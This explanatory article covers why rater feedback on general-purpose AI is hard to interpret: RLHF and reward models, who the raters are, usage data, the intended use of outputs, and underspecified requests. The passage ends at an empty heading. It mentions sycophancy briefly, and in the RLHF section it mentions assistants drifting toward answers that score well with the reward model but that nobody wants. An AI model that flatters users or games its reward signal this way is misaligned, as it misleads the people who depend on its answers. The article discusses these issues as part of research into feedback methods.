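# Why users struggle to give meaningful feedback on general-purpose AI

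## How people's feedback on AI is collected, and how the systems became general

Human feedback on AI is what people report about the quality of an AI system's output, such as which of two answers they prefer, how many points out of five an answer deserves, or what they would change in it. Developers use this feedback to train systems and to compare them. The best-known way of training on it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI credited RLHF when it announced the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and other developers also use it.

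In RLHF, the people who judge outputs, called raters, need some idea of what a good output would be. When a system has one job, raters can get that idea from the job. A news summariser, for example, should produce short, accurate summaries of news. A general-purpose AI is a system that its developer offers for a wide and open range of tasks, so a rater may have to guess what a particular answer is for.

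### From one choice to a trained assistant

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow requests. Its developer has trained it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then on examples of requests with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text with more questions. The developer still needs to find out which of several passable replies people prefer.

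*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation they must give tomorrow. One reply tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. If a rater sees both and picks the second, the developer stores the request, the chosen reply and the rejected one. This record is a preference label.

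From tens of thousands of such labels the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it puts out a single number instead of text: a score for a given answer to a given request. Training consists of making the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the labels:

L = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

r_chosen is the reward model's current score for the reply the rater picked, and r_rejected is its score for the other reply. If the two scores are equal, L is about 0.69. If the chosen reply is two points ahead, L falls to 0.13. If it is two points behind, L is 2.13, and training pushes the chosen reply's score up and the other's down.

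The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of pairwise comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of two points means a chance of about 88 percent. L is the negative logarithm of the chance that the reward model gives to the choice the rater actually made. (Anyone who looks the formula up should know that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, print it with the two scores swapped. Minimising that version would raise the scores of whatever raters turned down.)

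The training loss leaves out much of what the rater thought. The strength of the preference is lost first. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of Anthropic's early work, which collected choices on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a win or loss for training. The label also doesn't show whether the chosen answer was correct, since both answers may be wrong and it records only which was better. And the formula has no term for what purpose the rater thought the answer should serve. A brisker person might have chosen the first reply to the panicking speaker for equally good reasons, and the label would have had the same form.

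Reward models also reproduce human choices imperfectly. Lambert and colleagues put their agreement with people at roughly 60 to 75 percent in research up to 2023, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

In the last step, the assistant generates answers to requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for human approval and the assistant can drift towards answers that score well but that nobody wants. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this training, used about 33,000 requests to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The raters judged answers only to produce the reward model's training data, and after that the reward model's scores replaced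 their judgments.

Since 2023, many developers have replaced the separate reward model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Both methods use the same kind of preference label.

### Forms of feedback, and who gives it

Choosing between two answers is the most common form of feedback, but researchers use many others. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers in which researchers used human feedback to steer or assess language models. Some researchers asked raters to rank up to nine answers. Others asked yes-or-no questions about particular attributes, or had raters place an answer on a scale. A few collected written comments, had people edit the output, or asked them to write the ideal answer. Comparison interfaces rarely let raters say that neither answer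 was good.

Some feedback comes from people who never meant to give any. Researchers have inferred approval from the sentiment of a conversation and treated votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow as ratings.

AI products also collect feedback as people use them. Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Lambert reproduces a pair ChatGPT showed him in which the answers barely differ in content. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and treat the one the customer selects as the preferred one. Depending on the product, companies train on these clicks or only use them to compare models, but a click is weak evidence for either purpose.

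Feedback on AI comes from annotators and users. Annotators are raters whom a developer pays or recruits, usually to judge answers to requests that someone else wrote. They have written instructions and paid time, but they don't need the answers themselves. Users need the answers for their own purposes. They may or may not rate them, and they have no instructions for doing so.

Published research has relied overwhelmingly on annotators. Almost all the papers that Kirk and colleagues examined used crowdworkers, and most employed fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. In one large Anthropic dataset, 20 people supplied 80 percent of the feedback. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, five people supplied half of it.

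Developers have not settled whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers to it, a question Lambert traces to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Having someone else judge the answers might reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already believe, because the judge would have no stake in the opinion behind the request. But it makes long conversations impractical to label, since these have to continue in real time.

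### From translation systems to general assistants

Early researchers on feedback had little need to consider what an answer was for. Of the papers Kirk and colleagues reviewed, 72 describe training a system on some notion of what people prefer or value. Twenty-two of those date from 2014 to 2019, before large language models became dominant. They deal mostly with machine translation and dialogue, in tasks such as translating TED talks or European Parliament speeches, recommending financial products, and helping people shop online.

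Most of these researchers scored a translation by its similarity to an existing human translation, or a dialogue by whether it had reached its goal, rather than asking people directly. They could do this because everyone involved knew what the system was supposed to achieve.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers trained a model on human comparisons of summaries. They asked raters, in effect, how good a summary was for its length. The raters often disagreed, but they all knew they were judging a summary. By 2022 the company was using much the same method to train InstructGPT to follow written instructions in general. ChatGPT followed that November, and OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

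The other 50 training papers in the review cover this later period, up to February 2023. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the field moved from specialist systems to general-purpose agents that handle many tasks through instructions or open-ended dialogue, and from simulated or automatic feedback to asking people directly. Researchers began to rely on human judgement at about the time that the systems being judged stopped having a fixed purpose. They also note that many papers aimed for "high-quality" output without much discussion of whether people agree on what that is.

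Usage data give a sense of how far the range of uses has since spread. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and used automatic classifiers to sort one message from each (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). By July 2025, some 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Three broad topics made up nearly 80 percent of use.

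United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a digest of the study, gives each category's share. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and brainstorming, made up about 29 percent. Seeking information grew from 14 to 24 percent. Writing fell from 36 percent to about a quarter, judging by the combined total of nearly 80 percent.

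Less common uses also matter to anyone who has to judge the answers. Chatterji and colleagues found that tutoring and teaching made up about 10 percent of messages, computer programming 4.2 percent, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 percent. Users asked for information or advice in about 49 percent of messages, asked the system to produce or do something in 40 percent, and expressed a view or a feeling in 11 percent. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent between June 2024 and June 2025.

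The study distinguishes between seeking information and seeking practical guidance. Someone who asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times is seeking information, and the right answer is the same for everyone of that age and gender. A request for a training plan is a request for practical guidance, and a good plan depends on the person's goals and fitness. An outsider who sees only the request may therefore not know enough to judge a reply that gives practical guidance, which is the largest category of use.

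These shares cover only some of one product's customers. The sample left out business and school accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of model training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series, still excludes enterprise accounts and the company's coding product Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Other samples show a different mix of uses. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyzed WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that writing was the most common use at 33 percent, followed by seeking information at 20, self-expression at 17, practical guidance at 15 and technical help at 9. Classifier error adds to the uncertainty. A separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), checked its classifiers against human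 labels. Agreement was high on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.55 on what the user intended.

Individual users have also begun using AI for more kinds of task. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened from October 2025 onwards and sorted their messages into 53 kinds of task. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds as in their first four weeks and were sending 50 percent more messages a day. The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a running total and can only go up. But participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also began with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved to more topics, including health and mental health. The same person may therefore use the same thumbs-up button to rate a recipe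 and advice about a symptom.

### What human labels still do in training

Human preference labels are now one of several sources of feedback used to train language models. Lambert divides the later training of a model into three kinds: imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third kind, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running the code, so no human rater is needed. Much of the recent growth in training has been of this kind.

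He says preference training mostly shapes style and the subtler qualities that people find hard to describe, and improves ability to a lesser extent. Developers combine it with training on problems that have checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on such problems, then finished with a stage that mixed those checks with reward models for general preferences.

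Even within preference training, the rater is often another AI system. Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 gave a language model two answers and a principle written by people, and asked it which answer fitted the principle better. More recently, developers have had an AI judge score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular request. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per request, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

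Lambert thinks AI feedback has clearly not fully replaced human data, and he reports that the industry treats human data as a major competitive advantage. Some early studies claimed that AI feedback could replace human feedback entirely, and they had their best results on chat. Later work found that the best mixture has people label the difficult cases and AI label the rest. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model.

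Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies, and he counts collecting human data among the most opaque parts of the process. Developers typically buy labels from specialist vendors. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and deliver data weekly for six weeks, with much of the early data wasted while the developer and vendor work out what they want. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer gathered it.

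Academic practice was not much better. Kirk and colleagues found that only nine of the 50 later papers properly documented who their raters were. Annotators work from long instructions full of priorities and corner cases. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, but for most commercial assistants, outsiders cannot find out what purpose, if any, the developer told annotators to have in mind.

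## Why judging an answer requires knowing what it is for

The intended use of an output is the purpose, audience and setting that someone has in mind for it. A system can also have an intended use, if its developer built it for a particular job. Researchers on automatic summarising discussed this idea long before chatbots. In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Sparck Jones (1998) divided the purpose of a summary into the situation in which people will use it, the audience who will read it, and how they will use it. For example, a summary may be for readers deciding whether to open the original, or for readers who will never see it. She considered purpose the most important influence on what a summary should be, and wrote that it is "impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for".

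### One trial, two summaries

Suppose someone gives an AI assistant the report of a drug trial and asks for a short summary. In the trial, 600 adults with frequent migraines took either a new drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, those on the drug had four fewer migraine days a month than before, and those on the placebo had two and a half fewer. The assistant writes two summaries of about 50 words each.

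> *Plain version.* People taking the new drug had migraines on four fewer days a month. People taking a dummy pill had two and a half fewer, so much of the improvement wasn't due to the drug. Some people became constipated. Nobody with heart disease took part, so if you have it, it's best to ask your doctor before taking the drug.

> *Technical version.* In a 12-week randomised, double-blind trial of 600 adults, the drug cut monthly migraine days by 1.5 more than placebo (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.2). Constipation affected 9% of the drug group and 3% of the placebo group. The trial excluded patients with cardiovascular disease. The manufacturer funded it.

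A patient with migraines wants to know whether to ask her doctor about the drug. The plain version is better for her because she can follow it and it tells her what to do if she has a heart condition. A physician deciding whether to prescribe it needs the technical version, because he has to know how large the drug's own effect was, how precise the estimate is and how often the side effect occurred.

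A journalist deciding whether the trial is worth a story could pick either version. Only the technical version includes who paid for the trial, but she could print the plain version's sentence about the dummy pill almost unchanged. Both leave out a limitation she needs to know about. The trial compared the new drug only with a placebo, so it cannot show whether the drug is better than existing ones.

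If a developer collected preference labels from the patient and the physician, the labels would contradict each other even though neither person had made a mistake.

Medical editors have written a standard for something close to the physician's summary. The Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) are guidelines for publishing trial results. *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* extended them to abstracts because readers often judge a trial on the abstract alone. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that some health professionals cannot get the full report. To agree on what an abstract should include, the group invited 109 people to a three-round survey and then held a meeting of 26, including trialists, statisticians and journal editors.

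*CONSORT recommendations in abstracts of randomised, controlled trials on migraine and headache* reproduces the checklist, which includes the trial's design, who could take part, how many people the researchers randomised and analysed, the size of the effect and its precision, important harms, the registration number and the source of funding. The technical version covers most of this, but a strict editor would ask for the registration number and the number of people analysed in each group.

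Summaries for patients have no standard as settled as this. *ReLay* (2026), a study of AI-written plain-language summaries, cites a finding that only 5.1 percent of leading health journals provide written instructions for such summaries, and that these journals vary substantially in content, format and quality. Annotators judging on a patient's behalf therefore mostly have to rely on their own idea of what patients need, without the kind of checklist they could consult when judging on a physician's behalf.

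### The argument in five steps

The example illustrates a more general argument about feedback on AI:

1. To call an output good is to apply some standard to it.
2. Much of that standard comes from the output's intended use.
3. A general-purpose system does not fix the intended use.
4. The rating task often does not supply it either.
5. So raters supply standards of their own, and these may differ.

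The problem of judging text without knowing its purpose is older than general-purpose AI. Sparck Jones complained in 1998 that people who built summarising systems often failed to state what the summaries were for. She suspected that they thought the purpose was obvious, or that they saw summarising as simple condensation that works the same way everywhere. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) still found that purpose received little attention in the field. Someone rating a system that only summarises medical trials knows the task, but may not know whether the summary is for patients or physicians. Someone rating a general-purpose assistant may also be unsure of the task.

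### Judging without a stated standard

People often choose between two answers without being able to say why. Kirk and colleagues say one reason to collect human feedback is that someone who could not describe or write an ideal answer may still recognise a good one. Such choices seem to contradict the claim that every judgement applies a standard.

People can apply a standard that they have never put into words. For example, a physician who reliably picks the summary with the confidence interval is applying one. If a rater's choices follow no pattern, each label records only what the rater happened to like at that moment. A developer who trains on such labels has chosen the standard for the rater, which is that an answer is good if the rater liked it.

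### What every reader needs

Factual accuracy seems to be an exception to the claim that standards come from use. A summary that reported ten fewer migraine days would be bad for the patient, the journalist and the physician alike, so an accuracy rule need not mention a reader. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters scored the accuracy of summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 by comparing each summary with its post. A summary that included anything absent from the post, however small, could score no higher than 5.

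Nearly every reader also wants clear English, and some requests, such as a sum, have one right answer no matter who makes them.

But the plain version of the trial summary breaks the OpenAI team's rule, because its advice to ask a doctor does not come from the trial report. Most people would still want a patient to have that advice. Sparck Jones had argued that a summary may need to include information its source lacks. A summary can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a patient who read only that "people taking the new drug had migraines on four fewer days a month" would probably credit the drug with the whole improvement.

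*Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluates AI summaries of clinical trials for three audiences, with different criteria for faithfulness to the source for each. For healthcare providers, the researchers concentrate on whether the summary correctly reports the drug's efficacy, adverse events, dosing and the kind of patient in the trial. For patients, they check whether the summary makes unsupported claims, compares risks and benefits, and plays down harms. For payers, who decide which treatments to cover, they look at the trial's main outcomes, their statistical significance and how the summary frames the comparison with other treatments.

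The researchers still tell the AI system not to add information from outside the source record, whichever audience it is writing for. So a summary should never make things up, but which omissions are serious depends on what the summary is for. One team of specialists designed this test, and patients might not judge by the criteria the team chose for them.

How much the standard for judging an answer depends on its intended use also varies with the request. The use may determine most of the standard for medical advice, but it determines almost none of it for a sum.

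Even within a named audience, the standard can depend on how much each reader knows. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared members of the general public with different levels of knowledge about a topic. Plain summaries worked better for people who knew little. People who knew more did better with complex summaries, even ones containing the original scientific text, and were more likely to skip parts of the plain ones. A patient who has read about migraine treatments for twenty years might prefer the technical version.

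Physicians also disagree with each other. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports that the same team's earlier evaluations of AI on medical tasks found low agreement among clinicians, and suggests that differences between medical specialties may partly explain this.

### Other places the use could come from

A user can state the intended use in the request. "Summarise this trial for my mother, who has migraines and a heart condition" gives an annotator almost everything needed to choose between the two versions. In such cases it doesn't matter that the system has no single purpose. Many requests give much less detail, and the next section covers how annotators handle them.

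Developers could also set a default by telling the assistant and the raters to assume that the reader is an interested adult with no special training, unless the request indicates otherwise. But Sparck Jones called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a misleading light, because she thought no single summary would suit all the contexts in which people use summaries, even moderately well.

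She offered no experiment to support this, and a default might well be good enough for most people. But it would fail those whose needs differ from it, such as the physician who forgets to mention his profession.

AI systems have also changed since 1998 in a way that affects her point. An assistant can now write a different summary for each reader, so nobody has to settle for a general-purpose one. But this makes it even more important for a rater to know who a summary was written for.

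### Good for its length, or good for its reader

Early summarisation studies gave raters detailed instructions but said little about who would read the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) described a good summary as a shorter text that has the essence of the original. They asked raters to weigh six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. "Purpose" meant that the summary should serve the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice, which is the writer's purpose rather than the reader's. The team described the reader only as someone who could see the summary but not the post. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) gave its annotators nearly the same description of a good summary.

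Stiennon and colleagues noted that a shorter or longer summary might be better, depending on how one trades brevity against coverage. Their trained models wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones in the dataset. When the team corrected for length, the share of comparisons their models won fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65 percent.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) asked raters, "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?" If one summary was twice as long as the other, raters were to treat each summary's length as its word budget and report which had used its budget better. Without this instruction, raters who valued information over brevity might keep choosing the longer text, and the model would learn to fill all the space it had.

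The question about length barely helps someone choose between the two trial summaries, because both are about 50 words long and neither is padded. The plain version uses some of its words to explain the dummy pill, while the technical version uses some to give a confidence interval. Whether those details are worth including depends on the reader. Kirk and colleagues suggest that if "good" is subjective, researchers should ask "how good is this summary for individual Y?"

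Sparck Jones had already sketched a way to test summaries by their use. Her example was a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. She thought the best test would be whether librarians bought the same books after reading the summary as they would have after reading the full review. The equivalent test for the physician would be whether he prescribes the drug to the same patients after reading the summary as he would after reading the whole report. She warned that such a study could need careful sampling and many decisions, since other things, such as price, also affect what librarians buy.

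The question about length is much easier to answer because a rater needs only the text on the screen, while the question about a reader requires facts about that reader. Kirk and colleagues warn that raters who put themselves in someone else's place may apply that person's values in a biased way.

Wu and colleagues wrote that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that defining good behaviour gets harder with more complex tasks on which people might disagree. General assistants lack a clear standard, and researchers have handled this in different ways. Kirk and colleagues report that OpenAI told the annotators for InstructGPT to infer the intent behind each request. Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret the concepts they were rating "as they see fit".

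### Whether raters' standards really differ

Raters who set their own standards might all choose the same one. Perhaps most people who see a request for a summary that doesn't say who it is for picture the same ordinary adult reader. Even when raters' standards differ, the label changes only if the difference changes which answer they choose. If one of the two trial summaries had claimed that the drug cures migraine, all three readers would have chosen the other.

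The agreement figures from summarisation research partly fit this more optimistic view. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, where random choice would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed among themselves about as often, 73 percent of the time on one subset, but this rose to about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that people can reach a common standard by talking, though discussion also lets one person point out a mistake that another missed.

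These figures don't explain why people disagreed. Two raters may choose differently because they imagined different readers, because one was careless, or because the summaries were about equally good. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to change the context while keeping the answers the same, as in the experiments described in the next section.

More direct evidence comes from a project that preceded Stiennon and colleagues' work. The researchers found that their raters had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. The raters liked summaries that copied heavily from the source, and they gave high scores to the trained model's summaries, which the researchers thought were fairly poor.

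Stiennon and colleagues tried to prevent a repeat. They trained raters on examples that explained the researchers' own choices, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. They defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". A small team set the standard and worked hard to teach it to the raters.

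This was feasible for Reddit posts. An assistant that people use for recipes, contracts and medical symptoms would need such a standard for each kind of use, and someone would have to work out each standard before the team could teach it to anyone.

### Users, annotators and ratings of whole systems

The argument applies least to users who rate answers to their own requests. The patient who asked for the trial summary, for example, already knows why she wanted it.

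She may still not know what the system is supposed to be able to do. Did the assistant read the whole report or only the abstract? Could it have checked whether the drug interacts with the one she already takes? If she assumes that such a check is beyond any chatbot, she may give a thumbs-up to a summary that should have disappointed her. Another patient with the same purpose but higher expectations might give the same summary a thumbs-down. Someone using a dedicated trial summariser can get some idea of what to expect from the product's description, while a general assistant's description is too broad to help much. (Whether the patient can tell that the summary is correct is a separate problem.)

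An annotator comparing two answers to a stranger's request to "summarise this trial" has to guess who asked and why. But the annotator may know more than the patient does about how the developer expects the system to behave, because they have the developer's instructions. Judging the answers well requires knowing both the user's purpose and the expected behaviour.

People also rate systems as a whole, for instance when they review an app or when a hospital chooses between two assistants. Even a rater who knows exactly what makes a good summary for each reader then has to decide how much each reader counts. Suppose assistant A's summaries deserve 6 out of 7 from patients and 3 from physicians, while assistant B's deserve 4 and 6. If patients make up a share w of the readers, the average scores are:

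A = 6w + 3(1 − w)

B = 4w + 6(1 − w)

Assistant A scores higher than assistant B only if more than 60 percent of readers are patients. With 80 percent patients, A scores 5.4 and B scores 4.4. With equal numbers of patients and physicians, A scores 4.5 and B scores 5. Two people could agree about every summary and still disagree about which assistant is better because they have different readers in mind. A star rating doesn't show which readers the rater was thinking of.

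### Intended use in law and model documentation

Legislators and companies also distinguish between systems with a stated purpose and systems without one. The main legal example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which defines both kinds. EU legislators were still working on the law in 2023 when the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised them, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

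The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of those definitions, defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. It specifies the purpose in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act defines a system's performance as its "ability ... to achieve its intended purpose".

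A "general-purpose AI model", by contrast, is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider markets it, and can be built into many other systems. A general-purpose AI system is a system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes. (The copy predates the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act to simplify its implementation.)

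The Act defines performance by purpose, but it defines general-purpose AI by the range of what it can do. A provider can make the definition of performance applicable by stating a very broad purpose, such as helping people with everyday questions. But a rater still couldn't use that purpose to choose between the plain and the technical summary.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that accompany a model and include a section on its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. IBM's *Incomplete usage definition risk for AI* (2025), an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, treats the lack of such information as a risk in itself. IBM warns that if nobody has specified how, where and for what people will use a model, the relevant risks may be difficult to identify and reduce.

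IBM's concern is harm rather than ratings, and the Act also deals mainly with harm. Both are evidence that people outside research think a system's use matters when judging it, but neither is evidence of how often raters disagree.

The Act also provides for companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists an annex to the Act on the technical documentation that the model's provider must give these companies. A company that used such a model to build a tool that summarises trials for patients could tell its raters that purpose, and they would then have good reason to prefer the plain version.

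## How raters judge requests that leave out the context

An underspecified request leaves out context, meaning the facts about the user, the purpose and the setting that a rater needs to tell a good answer from a bad one. "Summarise this trial" is underspecified because it could come from a patient or a physician. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Is coffee good for you?" A reply about antioxidants and alertness might satisfy most people, but someone with high blood pressure needs a different one. They suggest that people leave out context to save time, or because they aren't sure what they need to know.

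### Asking annotators to guess

OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to infer the intent behind each request, which in effect meant telling them to guess. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company's paper on the model, about four-fifths of the requests behind the preference labels came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. A team of about 40 contractors judged the answers, and OpenAI asked them to skip a request if the task was very unclear.

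OpenAI gave annotators more detailed instructions for the final evaluations. A helpful answer should address the question the customer meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It should not invent context, so a polite reply to an email shouldn't say that the sender is free next weekend. In borderline cases, annotators had to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

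Under this last rule, annotators judge by their own purpose instead of the customer's. An annotator who doesn't know what a confidence interval is would prefer the plain version of the trial summary, even if a physician had sent the request.

Annotators marked about 8 percent of requests as ambiguous or unclear, but this counts only the requests where they noticed a problem. An annotator who assumes a patient is asking, and never considers that it could be a physician, has no reason to mark the request as ambiguous.

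The OpenAI researchers acknowledged that annotators could misunderstand what a customer meant. They had at first asked annotators whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. Toxic text is harmful coming from a chatbot, for example, but useful for training a program to detect it. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. In effect they gave annotators an intended use, which may not have been the one the customer had in mind.

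The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, and a separate group agreed 77 percent of the time. The researchers considered this quite high for such a complex task. But agreement shows only that the annotators made similar choices, and they would agree just as often if they all had the same mistaken idea of the customer.

### How guesses about other people go wrong

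Researchers who evaluate search engines have faced this problem for longer, since the relevance of a web page depends on what the searcher wanted. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) cites a finding by Chouldechova and Mease that people who entered a search query give more valuable judgements of its results than people who didn't. In the 2022 study, students judged results for other people's queries, and the researchers warned that this might make the labels less reliable.

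In *The Influence of Commercial Intent of Search Results on Their Perceived Relevance* (2015), student judges worked from written descriptions of what each searcher was looking for. The author called even this "only the second-best solution" and used it because preparing the results had already taken so much work.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers said they had expressed in their posts with the emotions that other people saw there. Agreement ranged from 0 (chance) to 0.45. Averaged across the emotions, human annotators identified only 24 to 29 percent of what the writers had reported. Purposes may be easier to read than feelings, because a request at least names a task. But an annotator who guesses why someone wants a summary is also guessing at something that only the writer knows.

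When annotators guess differently, their labels may conflict. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of answers. Excluding cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, the researchers found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in the other. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. In 20 percent of the sample from one dataset and 22 percent from the other, the request was underspecified and the two answers followed different but valid readings of it. For example, someone had asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer was a speech by the server about how robust it was, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into.

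Length was the most common cause of disagreement, cited in 38 percent of cases in one dataset and 44 percent in the other, though a disagreement could have more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues treat length as a matter of individual taste, but some disagreements over length may also come from missing context. For example, annotators saw a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Someone who imagined the customer standing in a jeweller's shop would probably prefer the short one. The researchers also had a separate category for disagreements over how much expertise an answer should assume, which made up 10 percent in each dataset. Missing context therefore probably contributes to more than a fifth of disagreements, although the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

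### How many requests need more context

To estimate how common underspecified requests are in the benchmarks researchers use to compare language models, Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 requests from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o, a language model, sort them into types. Of these requests, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own requests. Anyone who later reuses a request lacks the original visitor's knowledge of what they wanted.

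| Type of request | What it means | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Several detailed answers are possible | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | There is a specific, short answer | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on opinions or values | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | Essential information is missing | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
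| Ambiguous | The words have more than one meaning | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

The shares add up to 142 percent because a request can belong to more than one type. The question about the best team, for example, is both incomplete and subjective.

Malaviya and colleagues make clear in their 2025 summary of the work that 76 percent is the share of requests that are open-ended, though people often quote it as the share that are underspecified. Some open-ended requests need little extra context because a good general explanation would suit nearly everyone who might ask.

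The researchers then asked three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) whether it would help to know more about each request before answering. All three answered yes for 1,881 of the 3,580 requests, or 53 percent. Requiring all three to agree makes this a cautious count, but "would help" is an easy standard to meet. The share is much higher than the 8 percent of requests that OpenAI's annotators marked as unclear. The two teams used different requests, but they also asked different questions, since a request can seem perfectly clear to someone who would still answer it better with more information.

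### Making up the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues used these 1,881 requests in their main experiment. They wrote the missing context as follow-up questions and answers, as though the assistant had asked the user for details before replying. When the request was for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the questions covered budget (economy, mid-range or luxury), preferred activities and travelling companions. Other questions were about the user's expertise, age or location, or how long and technical the answer should be.

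The same three models wrote up to ten questions per request, each with a set of possible answers. For each request, the researchers randomly picked one model's set of questions and kept only those that all three models rated as important, which left about nine questions per request.

The researchers then had 251 people check the context for 154 of the requests, with three people looking at each. Three models had unanimously approved the questions, but most of the checkers considered only about 76 percent of them important. (This figure is unrelated to the 76 percent of requests that are open-ended.) They also found 90 percent of the answer sets realistic, 80 percent diverse enough to call for different replies, and 75 percent complete.

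Finally, GPT-4o chose one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other. These answers describe a plausible user who may differ from the real one. For example, nobody knows whether the person who wanted to visit Switzerland was short of money. The experiment can therefore show whether context changes people's judgements, but not whether it brings them closer to what the original user wanted. Nine details are also more than most people would give, and the researchers did not test whether fewer would have the same effect.

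They compared three settings:

- **No context.** The models answer the bare request, and raters see only the request and the two answers. This is how most evaluations work.
- **Context for the rater only.** The models answer the bare request, but raters also see the follow-up questions and answers, so only the judging changes.
- **Context for both.** The models see the context before they answer, and raters see it too.

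Malaviya and colleagues used three pairs of models that were adjacent on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time. For each pair, they chose 100 requests and had three people judge the answers to each one in each setting, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Raters could choose either answer or call a tie, and they gave a reason. Five AI models also judged each pair on all the requests, but no model judged its own answers. The study was published in a journal in 2025, but the models all date from 2024.

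### How much agreement rose

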